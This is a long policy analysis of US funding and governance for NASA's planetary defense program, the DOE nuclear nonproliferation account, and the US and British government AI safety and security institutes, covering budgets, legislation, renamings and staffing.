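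The 2023 total comes from The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Exploration Budget Dataset*, a public spreadsheet that generally counts obligations rather than outlays. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives a slightly lower total, $135.5 million, from after NASA revised its 2023 spending plan.

### Laws and asteroid scares

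Alarming events in space have tended to prompt legislation. In 1989 the asteroid Asclepius passed close to Earth, and the next year Congress ordered a study of how to search for others. In 1994 a comet struck Jupiter, and a House bill called for a survey of asteroids at least a kilometer wide. In 2004 astronomers discovered Apophis, which for a time seemed to have a real chance of hitting Earth. The following year Congress passed the law requiring NASA to find 90% of the larger near-Earth objects.

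The 2005 law came without funding, and for the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. Dreier notes that this was about 0.02% of the agency's budget and less than it spent on travel for headquarters staff.

The first large increase followed a change in NASA's plans for astronauts. The Obama administration canceled a program to return people to the Moon and told NASA to send them to an asteroid by 2025. For fiscal 2011, NASA requested about five times as much money for asteroid searches as the year before, partly because the searches might find "destinations and resources" for astronauts. The money came a year late, in fiscal 2012, probably because Congress funded NASA through a full-year stopgap in 2011.

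NASA doubled its request again for fiscal 2014. By then it wanted to use a robotic spacecraft to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could visit it, and it needed more searches to find a suitable one.

In February 2013, an asteroid about 18 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, shattering windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. Dreier thinks the explosion is unlikely to have caused the increase, because the White House had already settled on the $40 million request by then.

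Dreier makes a strong case that the timing of the increases depended on human spaceflight, but the case that the law was unimportant is weaker. An influential National Research Council report set out in early 2010 what larger budgets could achieve, and NASA might not have asked for more money without a legal duty to search. There were only a few large increases, so a slow effect of the law would be hard to detect. But the scares and the 2005 mandate clearly did not bring money quickly.

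### The deflection test

DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, was the program's first space mission. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed the spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and changed its orbit. Neither asteroid was a danger to Earth. Hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft is still the only deflection method NASA has demonstrated.

Congress began paying for DART before NASA formally proposed to build it. NASA requested $50 million for planetary defense for each of 2017 and 2018, and received $60 million and $76 million. Dreier attributes this mainly to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the mission and needed work for its engineers. The laboratory was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun and had no other planetary mission to lead. It sought support from legislators and NASA, and NASA centers became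 interested in the mission because it would test some of their technology.

Growth usually began with NASA's own requests, but DART is a partial exception. From fiscal 2012 to 2016, NASA received exactly what it requested, which suggests that Congress had little interest in changing the figure. In 2018, when a particular laboratory stood to benefit, Congress gave 52% more than NASA requested.

Between 2017 and 2018 the total planetary defense budget rose by 27%, but the part outside DART fell by 20%, from $43.9 million to $35 million. That part pays for most of the searching, so some observatories may have received less money while the program grew. Funding outside DART recovered to $59 million in 2019.

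### NEO Surveyor's long wait

NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight. It can also search closer to the direction of the Sun than ground-based telescopes can. Its designers first proposed it, as NEOCam, to NASA's Discovery program, which selects planetary missions costing roughly $500 million to $1 billion by competition. NEOCam reached the final stage and received money for further study, but NASA never selected it for Discovery.

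The competition was a poor fit because NASA chose missions mainly for their scientific value. A catalog of dangerous asteroids has some scientific value, but its main purpose is to protect the public. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites a group of asteroid and comet researchers who said other scientists did not see such work as valuable, which made it hard for the telescope to win. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, also concluded in 2019 that planetary defense was at a disadvantage when competing with exploration for money.

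In fiscal 2018 NASA gave planetary defense its own line in the budget, on the same level as its Mars program. The telescope no longer had to win a science competition, and in 2019 NASA announced plans to build it. Officials predicted that the telescope would let the agency reach the 90% goal 15 years sooner than it could with ground telescopes alone.

A separate budget line did not guarantee full funding for the telescope project. In fiscal 2021, NASA gave the project less than the project had requested. The fiscal 2023 budget request proposed a cut, and the project received $90 million that year, although NASA had projected that it would need $174.2 million. An authorization act passed in 2022 had directed NASA to prioritize the telescope.

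In May 2021 NASA expected the telescope to cost between $896 million and $991 million over its whole life and to launch in the first half of 2026. The project then had to make a new plan, and in November 2022 NASA committed to a cost of $1.595 billion and a launch no later than June 2028.

A budget shortfall in one year can raise a project's total cost by changing the order of the work. In fiscal 2023 the team concentrated on the telescope's instrument, the riskiest part, and postponed work on the spacecraft that would carry it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the project for NASA, then had to renegotiate its contracts with two suppliers, BAE Systems and the Space Dynamics Laboratory. According to the auditors, the new terms added $136 million to the contracts.

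The $84.2 million shortfall in 2023 probably does not account for all of the increase in the telescope's cost, which was between $604 million and $699 million. The auditors attribute the new plan to funding constraints, but the 2021 estimate came before the preliminary design was complete, and early estimates for spacecraft are often too low. The $136 million is a better guide to the cost of the disruption, and even that is about 1.6 times the 2023 shortfall.

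The project then had little money for further unexpected costs. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 capped most of the spending that Congress approves each year, and NASA gave the telescope no reserve money until fiscal 2025. In March 2025 the known risks still exceeded the reserve. NASA planned to bring forward reserves from later years, and the auditors' calculations suggested that the project could stay within its $1.6 billion budget.

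NEO Surveyor's prospects have since improved. By Kiraly's figures, Congress gave it $33.7 million more than requested for fiscal 2026. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that the telescope was ahead of schedule, and Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* says launch is planned for September 2027. BAE Systems received the sunshade ahead of schedule in May 2026, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*.

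The telescope has also avoided the cuts proposed for the rest of NASA's science. Dreier reports that the White House's request for fiscal 2027 still funds it, along with two other large missions close to launch. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* describes the House committee's $283.7 million for the year as a minimum, and AGU describes it as enough to keep the launch on schedule. The current stopgap funding probably does the project little harm, because the telescope was already near its peak cost in fiscal 2026.

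An asteroid scare may have contributed to the 2026 increase, but it is hard to attribute much of the increase to it. In January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%, high enough for NASA to notify the rest of the government. Further observations soon showed that an impact was extremely unlikely. Congress voted the extra $33.7 million about a year later, but it was also rejecting cuts across NASA's science budget, and the telescope was in its most expensive phase.

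### A planned drop and an unplanned shortage

NASA's fiscal 2026 request included these projections, in millions of dollars:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor | 266.3 | 305.5 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Everything else | 38.0 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 |
| Planetary defense total | 304.2 | 346.3 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 74.0 |

Suppliers can anticipate the 77% fall planned for 2028, after the telescope is built, because they know when their contracts end. Funding for everything else would rise by 8% that year.

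DART followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 2019, NASA projected that the mission's costs would fall from $66.4 million in 2021 to $9.1 million in 2022, the year the spacecraft hit its target asteroid.

A better test of instability is to compare what a project receives in a year with what its plan required. In 2023, NEO Surveyor received $84 million less than it needed, a 48% shortfall that forced the team to postpone work and renegotiate contracts. Its budget is due to fall by $268 million in 2028, but that drop is part of the plan and should not cause similar disruption if NASA provides the planned $37.1 million.

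The test should use the last plan made before a cut, because an agency can make almost any cut look planned by revising the plan afterward. After NASA approved a new budget and launch date for NEO Surveyor in November 2022, for example, the mission was officially on track again, even though it would launch about two years later than first intended.

A planned drop in funding can also harm a field if no other project follows. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that NASA might launch no more planetary defense missions after NEO Surveyor, because its budget projections include no money for another. Scientists have urged NASA to practice sending a spacecraft quickly past an asteroid that might hit Earth. Other proposals include more deflection tests and a launch every two years.

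NASA's planetary defense office says it can't write a detailed plan without knowing how much money to expect, while the managers of NASA's science budget say they can't forecast the money without a detailed plan. In response to the audit, NASA promised an internal roadmap by 31 March 2027, about six months before the planned launch of the NEO Surveyor telescope. NEO Surveyor will have taken 11 years from its 2016 concept study to launch. Even a much simpler successor would probably follow only after a gap of several years, and engineers with relevant experience might move to other work in the meantime.

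### What the program left undone

The auditors credit NASA with a lot of progress on limited resources. Astronomers had found about 45% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by April 2025, up from 24% in September 2014. NASA had also set up a warning procedure and held five impact-response exercises with FEMA, the federal disaster agency. But it missed the 2020 deadline for finding 90% of these objects, and the auditors say its searches never had enough money to meet it.

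The search program's budget has grown much less than the total planetary defense budget. It was $41 million in fiscal 2025, almost the same as the $40.5 million NASA spent on asteroid observations in 2014. Prices rose by roughly a third over that period, so the program could buy roughly a quarter less.

Ground-based telescopes have made 97% of the discoveries of larger objects, and the equipment NASA uses for these surveys is more than 21 years old on average. Pan-STARRS, an observatory in Hawaii, has two old cameras that need replacing, and manufacturers no longer supply some parts for aging telescopes. Many staff at the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona may retire soon, and its grants aren't designed to pay for training their successors.

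Discoveries of larger objects fell from nearly 500 in 2014 to about 400 in 2024. Observatory officials attribute the variation to weather, changes in what their telescopes can see, and the telescopes' age and maintenance. The remaining objects may also be harder to find. Lack of money therefore explains only part of the decline.

Two new telescopes, NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, could together raise the number of asteroid detections tenfold. Astronomers then have to observe each new object again to work out its path. Older telescopes could do much of this work, but their managers don't know what role NASA will give them or how it will fund that role.

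Radar can measure an asteroid's path precisely, but the United States has lost much of its radar capacity. The Arecibo radar telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in December 2020 after poor maintenance. The main remaining dish, at Goldstone in California, can study only about 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year because NASA also uses it to communicate with spacecraft. NASA planned to close it for maintenance from 2026 to 2028. A 2023 study recommended a new national radar facility, but nobody had acted on it by the time of the audit. A larger NASA budget might not have solved the problem, because NASA doesn't build observatories on the ground and the National Science Foundation doesn't build them for planetary defense.

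NASA has also been short of people to manage the program. In May 2025 its Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and several part-time staff. The much smaller asteroid program of 2014 also had one full-time civil servant. The office had to coordinate a strategy with 42 tasks, and in some other NASA offices, nobody knew who was supposed to carry out their office's tasks.

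Two internal reviews in 2023 reached similar conclusions about staffing and organization. NASA's policy office never released its review because it expected objections from senior managers, and the agency announced in March 2025 that it was closing the policy office. The planetary defense office proposed new positions and a higher rank for its leader. Managers discussed the proposal in March 2024 but had not acted on it by January 2025. NASA has since promised to give the planetary defense office a better management structure.

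The asteroid Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. An asteroid of its size comes that close about once every 7,500 years. NASA plans to study Apophis after the flyby with OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft that has already collected material from another asteroid. The fiscal 2026 budget request would have canceled the mission, but Congress gave it $20 million. Dani DellaGiustina, the mission's lead scientist, says its value for planetary defense helped save it.

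## The US nuclear nonproliferation budget

The Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account is about seven times the size of NASA's planetary defense budget, and its total has changed much less. Congress provided $2,490 million for fiscal 2023, $2,581 million for 2024, $2,396 million for 2025 and $2,367 million for 2026. The White House has requested $2,390 million for 2027. Within the account, though, one large program has lost nearly all its funding, and Congress and the White House disagree about how to divide the rest.

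### What the account buys

A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are very hard to make, so a large part of the DNN account goes to reducing the number of places where someone could steal them. One program converts research reactors to uranium fuel that is unsuitable for weapons. By the end of fiscal 2025 it had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 reactors and medical isotope plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The same program keeps mobile facilities ready to package nuclear material abroad and remove it. For 2027 it plans to remove 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material from other countries or confirm its disposal. For comparison, international inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

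Global Material Security works to prevent the theft and smuggling of nuclear and radioactive material, including material that could go into a "dirty bomb." For example, hospitals have used machines containing cesium to irradiate blood, and the program had eliminated 389 of the 436 such machines in the United States by the end of 2025. It also trains foreign police to find smuggled material and gives some of them radiation detectors.

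Another program reviews about 10,000 export license applications a year and supports International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. About a third of the account goes to research and development. This work includes satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions and methods of tracing nuclear material to its source. The account also funds the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose scientists search for nuclear devices and help disable them.

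### How the mix has changed

The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those for 2023 come from Nikitin (2024), *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, and the rest from the Department of Energy.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material Management and Minimization | 464 | 496 | 328 | 275 | 328 | 266 |
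| Global Material Security | 533 | 524 | 492 | 390 | 525 | 391 |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 231 | 212 | 227 | 221 | 212 | 214 |
| Research and development | 768 | 766 | 778 | 747 | 809 | 819 |
| Construction | 72 | 77 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Counterterrorism and emergency response | 470 | 503 | 531 | 630 | 531 | 686 |
| Pensions, leftover money and other items | −47 | 3 | 0 | −28 | −48 | 14 |
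| Total | 2,490 | 2,581 | 2,396 | 2,285 | 2,367 | 2,390 |

The row above the total can be negative because Congress appropriates less when an agency has unspent money from earlier years. NNSA's appropriation rose by almost 4% in 2024, but its programs had slightly less to spend because it used only $20 million of leftover money, compared with $123 million in 2023.

For 2026, the White House wanted to cut the account by $111 million. The House Appropriations Committee proposed a much deeper cut, to $1,984 million, 17% below the 2025 level. Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the responsible subcommittee, said the bill "effectively guts our efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons" (Nikitin 2025, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*). The final law restored about three-quarters of the money the White House had wanted to cut.

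Congress also rejected most of the White House's plan for dividing the money. It gave Global Material Security $135 million more than requested and kept counterterrorism and emergency response at its 2025 level instead of raising it by 19%. The request would have ended a project to convert six high-performance American research reactors to safer fuel. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* said this was to support higher-priority national security work. Congress kept the program that pays for these conversions at $143 million rather than cutting it to $63 million as requested. NNSA now plans to continue the project through fiscal 2027.

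The 2027 request revives much of the rejected plan, and the White House seems to want a permanently smaller Global Material Security program. The $391 million requested for 2027 is almost exactly what the White House wanted for 2026, before Congress added money. The Department of Energy projects that the budget will reach only $423 million by 2031, still 20% below the 2026 level. The department attributes the smaller budget to money left over from 2026, which is a plausible explanation for only a single year.

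The House committee has again proposed less than the White House. Its 2027 bill would provide $2,085 million, 12% less than in 2026, and the committee says the cuts are meant to make other countries less dependent on American money. The competing Senate draft would spend more on the NNSA than the House bill (Defense Daily, *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*). If Congress settles on a figure in between, as it did for 2026, the account will probably stay close to its present size.

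### From destroying plutonium to using it

The United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 metric tons of plutonium left over from their weapons programs. The United States planned to turn its share into fuel for power stations and began building a plant in South Carolina to do this. The plant's estimated cost rose sharply, and the Department of Energy stopped building it in 2018. The replacement plan, called "dilute and dispose," was to mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it in New Mexico.

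The new method needed more gloveboxes (sealed workstations) in South Carolina. That project also ran late, and the department raised the top of the project's cost range to $775 million in its 2024 budget request. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the department to halt dilute and dispose, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. He wanted surplus plutonium to be available as fuel for new kinds of reactors.

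NNSA is ending the glovebox project and plans to transfer the equipment to a factory for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. It is also giving its weapons program a Los Alamos facility for dismantling old pits, because it can be used to help make new ones. The department has identified 19.7 metric tons of surplus plutonium that companies could use as fuel, and NNSA wants to reclassify some of the rest as vital to defense.

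Spending on plutonium disposal, including construction, fell from $359 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2026, and the 2027 request would cut it to $79 million. These changes explain most of the recent movement in the DNN total. Funding for the rest of the account was almost flat, at $2,222 million in 2024, $2,209 million in 2025 and $2,210 million in 2026.

The president's order didn't cause the whole decline. Congress had set the 2025 budget two months earlier, and the department had already asked for less, partly because it had leftover money. Part of the 2027 cut is a change in bookkeeping, because the Los Alamos facility will keep operating with money from the weapons budget. A technician there might keep the same job but would be helping to build weapons instead of getting rid of them, so a count of jobs would miss the loss of nonproliferation work.

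### When the other country withdraws

The Pentagon has its own nonproliferation program, Cooperative Threat Reduction. Congress created it in late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. It helped remove all the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

At first Congress gave the program no new money but let the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million from other defense accounts. Some of that authority expired before officials could use it. Congress later gave the program its own appropriation, generally between $300 million and $500 million a year, though it rose slightly above that range in the early 2010s. In the early 2020s the program received about $350 million a year. As with DNN, Congress has resisted cuts proposed by the White House. For fiscal 2021 the administration proposed cutting the program from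 about $374 million to $239 million, and Congress provided about $360 million.

The Pentagon normally has three years to commit this money, which suits projects that depend on negotiations with foreign governments. But that time can't help if the other government ends the cooperation. Russia announced in October 2012 that it would not renew the program's underlying agreement, which expired in June 2013. The Pentagon had to stop helping Russia dismantle missiles and destroy chemical weapons, although the program's budget was near its peak. The Pentagon could use the money elsewhere, and the program soon helped destroy Syria's chemical weapons.

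The Department of Energy kept working on the security of Russian nuclear material under a narrower agreement until December 2014, when Russia ended most of that work too. Congress has also restricted the work. Since fiscal 2015, appropriations laws have barred DNN spending on certain activities in Russia unless the administration issues a waiver, according to Nikitin. Groups that test AI models have a similar problem, because a grant can't replace access to a model if the company that owns it withdraws it.

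In response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Congress added emergency money to the DNN account, $161 million in fiscal 2023 and $144 million in 2024, partly to protect Ukrainian nuclear power plants and radioactive sources. The table leaves out these sums. If they are included, the account fell by 12% in 2025 instead of 7%. The drop shows that emergency money can disappear quickly, but it does not necessarily mean that NNSA's regular programs suffered.

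### The staffing shocks of 2025

NNSA's small federal staff directs and checks the work of the tens of thousands of contractors who run its laboratories and factories. On 13 February 2025 the Energy Department began dismissing NNSA employees who were still on probation, as part of the administration's drive to shrink the government. Press reports put the number dismissed at 300 to 350, out of a federal workforce of roughly 2,000, but the department said it was fewer than 50.

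NNSA withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals within about a day. Managers had trouble telling some employees to come back because those employees had already lost access to their work email. Few people permanently lost their jobs, but the episode may have made others less willing to stay.

That October, during the government shutdown, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 employees and kept fewer than 400 at work. It had not furloughed federal staff during any previous shutdown since its founding in 2000. Leftover money had delayed the furloughs until 20 October, almost three weeks into the shutdown. Many contractors could keep working longer on unspent program funds.

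These numbers cover the whole agency, which spends most of its budget on weapons, so they don't show how many nonproliferation staff were affected. Staff losses also wouldn't appear in the DNN total, because NNSA pays most of its federal staff from a separate salaries account. The agency has requested $577 million for that account for 2027, enough for 1,992 full-time staff. The House committee would hold it at $525 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senators asked about proposed cuts to nonproliferation staff at a hearing in April 2026.

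### What protects the account

The government counts DNN as national defense, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) shows. This can help DNN when Congress limits spending. The 2023 budget deal, for example, capped defense separately from other programs and allowed it to grow. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting DNN by only 5%, far less than the cuts it proposed for NASA and the National Science Foundation.

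DNN's classification as defense spending protects it less from weapons programs, which compete for the same money. The House committee's 2027 bill would cut DNN by 12% while raising NNSA's regular weapons budget by 8%. The White House wants to raise the weapons budget by 35% and DNN by 1%, which would reduce DNN's share of NNSA's budget from 9.3% to 7.3%.

National laboratories probably give the account more dependable support. Global Material Security works through 11 of them and spends over 95% of its money through the laboratories and American businesses, though many of the threats it deals with are abroad. A cut therefore eliminates jobs in congressional districts. The laboratories also do much more weapons work than nonproliferation work, which helps keep their scientists and equipment available when nonproliferation money is short.

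Since these skills are hard to replace, DNN has a budget line for preserving them, the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program. It pays for the experts, facilities and basic science that several other programs need. Its budget rose from $125 million in 2025 to $162 million in 2026, and the White House has requested $174 million for 2027. Congress has supported the program, and so has the administration, even though it wants to cut other parts of the account.

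Committee members can also defend a program they know well. The House committee approved its 2026 bill over Kaptur's objection, but the final law gave DNN $383 million more than that bill did. For 2027, the armed services committees in both chambers have endorsed the full $2,390 million request in authorization bills, which don't themselves provide funding.

Some legal obligations have protected nonproliferation work better than others. A defense law requires NNSA to eliminate the remaining cesium blood irradiators by the end of 2027, and the agency has made this a priority. The plutonium agreement with Russia gave much weaker protection. Russia suspended its part in 2016, and in 2025 a presidential order was enough to halt most of the American work. The exception was for South Carolina, which could go to court and had obtained a settlement in 2020 with a $600 million payment and a 2037 deadline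 for removing 9.5 metric tons of plutonium.

Most AI safety researchers have none of these protections. They work for private groups or companies, usually with no law requiring their work and no budget line for a committee to defend. If a donor leaves, no network of national laboratories will keep the team together until another arrives. One small part of the field is an exception, because the DNN account pays for government experts to test advanced AI models for information about nuclear and radiological weapons. This testing is part of the counterterrorism program, which the White House wants to expand.

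## Government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain

The main US office for testing advanced AI is a small center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Britain has a larger institute within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No law specifically establishes either body. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the names, Britain in February and the United States in June. They may have been giving up safety work, or only describing it differently to make it easier to defend.

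### Britain's new name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on the £100 million taskforce it had announced that April. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said the institute would concentrate on security risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or in making chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

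The institute's stated mission hardly changed. It had aimed to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI, and in April 2025 DSIT described the aim as "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (DSIT, 2025).

The institute's later work also went beyond security in the ordinary sense. In July 2025 it launched The Alignment Project, a fund later supported by OpenAI, for research on keeping AI systems under human control. This research would be needed even if no criminal or hostile state misused AI.

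By March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report from DSIT (2026). A department has reason to present its own institute favorably, but AI companies' documents support the claim that it does useful work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

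The institute's leaders have close ties to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

### The American center's new mission

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. It grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. President Trump revoked that order in his first week back in office, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. No law required the institute to exist, so the administration could probably have closed it. Instead, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in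 June 2025.

Lutnick kept much of the old work. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he told the center to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But he limited these tests to "demonstrable risks." A strict reading of that phrase could exclude the danger of people losing control of an AI system, which researchers may be unable to demonstrate until it is too late to prevent it.

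He also told the center to assess foreign competitors' AI and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments," tasks that have little to do with safety. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the center's five areas of focus. Two were the spread of AI through the US economy and its adoption abroad, and a third was tracking competition with China. The other two, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries, are closer to the center's original mission.

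The center still tested many models. In 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including for biological and cyber abilities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and companies often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed. Testing these versions shows what a model can do if someone defeats its protections.

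The center also kept some prominent researchers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in the summer of 2026. Transformer considered its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, though the British institute had more than three times as many people.

### Lost directors and withheld reports

The center's position worsened in 2026. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

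In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and by November the center still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

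The Associated Press goes too far in saying the center has stopped publishing its research. NIST lists a more recent paper from the center on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. But companies, foreign governments and voters can't use a paper on good practice to find out whether a particular model is dangerous.

The center also had little influence on the biggest decisions of the year. It appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department blocked access to them, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. Transformer reports that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders.

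### A third name and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This time the new name changed very little. The opening description of the center's role on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI."

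A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes its purpose as keeping the United States ahead. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the government should do about them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

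The force's work overlaps with the center's. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards among the force's subjects. Trump doesn't seem to have given the center a formal role in the force, so the force could use the center's tests or make its own recommendations without them.

The White House's plan to bring in three of the center's senior officials may matter more. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a White House official who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press described the arrangement as informal.

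Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Its weak role in the decisions about Mythos and Fable supports their case. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the center's findings to suit the industry. The removal of Burns and the halt to published assessments make that fear reasonable, but they also show that being inside the Commerce Department did not protect the center.

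### What "up to $10 million" guarantees

The center received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its regular funding stayed the same while its name, mission and directors changed.

Even that small sum is not guaranteed. In instructions accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending act, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of it to expand that work through the center. Because the center's share has no minimum, NIST could give it $4 million, spend the other $51 million on AI research elsewhere in the agency, and still comply.

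Agencies usually follow such instructions even when they aren't legally binding, because the same committees will decide their next budget. The fiscal 2026 act made these instructions binding. NIST also needs the committees' approval before it cuts or moves money from a program that the statement names. This makes it harder for NIST to shift money away from the center after planning to spend it there, but the amount set for the center is still a maximum, not a minimum.

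Even the center's supporters tend to overlook the distinction. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 companies, universities and other organizations asked Congress for more money for NIST. Their letter described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center (ARI 2026).

The center can also get money from other sources. Transformer puts the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, because the center received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies update their technology. The loan money will run out, and the center may have to repay it from later budgets.

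The administration wants a much larger increase for fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) describes a plan to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. Gates and Szakal don't explain why their starting figure is $1 million higher than the usual one. The request would cut NIST's laboratory programs, which include the center, by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

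The increase is not yet law. The House committee's bill would provide $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the White House requested, but that total doesn't show how much the center would get. If Congress names no figure for the center, NIST could still choose to fund most of the increase, though other laboratories would have to give up more. The current stopgap funding makes a quick increase to $28 million unlikely.

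### Bills to put the center into law

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029. It would also block some state AI laws for three years, a provision most Democrats opposed. By the summer its sponsors had not introduced it as a whole and were trying to pass parts of it as separate bills.

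Even if the draft became law, the appropriations committees could still appropriate $10 million instead of $100 million. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the $100 million as independent of the uncertainty of annual appropriations.

One of the separate bills, H.R. 9363, has advanced further in Congress. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop reports that the vote was unanimous. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

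The $20 million is less than the $28 million the White House has requested. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks the center needs about $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly how much the center would need. But Transformer's sources say a procedural limit on new spending stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Money was not the main thing the committee's bill would provide.

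The bill's most practical benefit might be in hiring. It would let the center appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president. Kratsios told the committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that testing experts could easily earn more at private companies. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress that includes the center's budget, which would make cuts easier to see.

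The bill would do much less to protect the center's independence. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and nothing in the bill would stop the White House from forcing out another director after four days. The center could publish its evaluations but would not have to, so the administration could keep them secret as it does now. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the center would have no power to regulate them.

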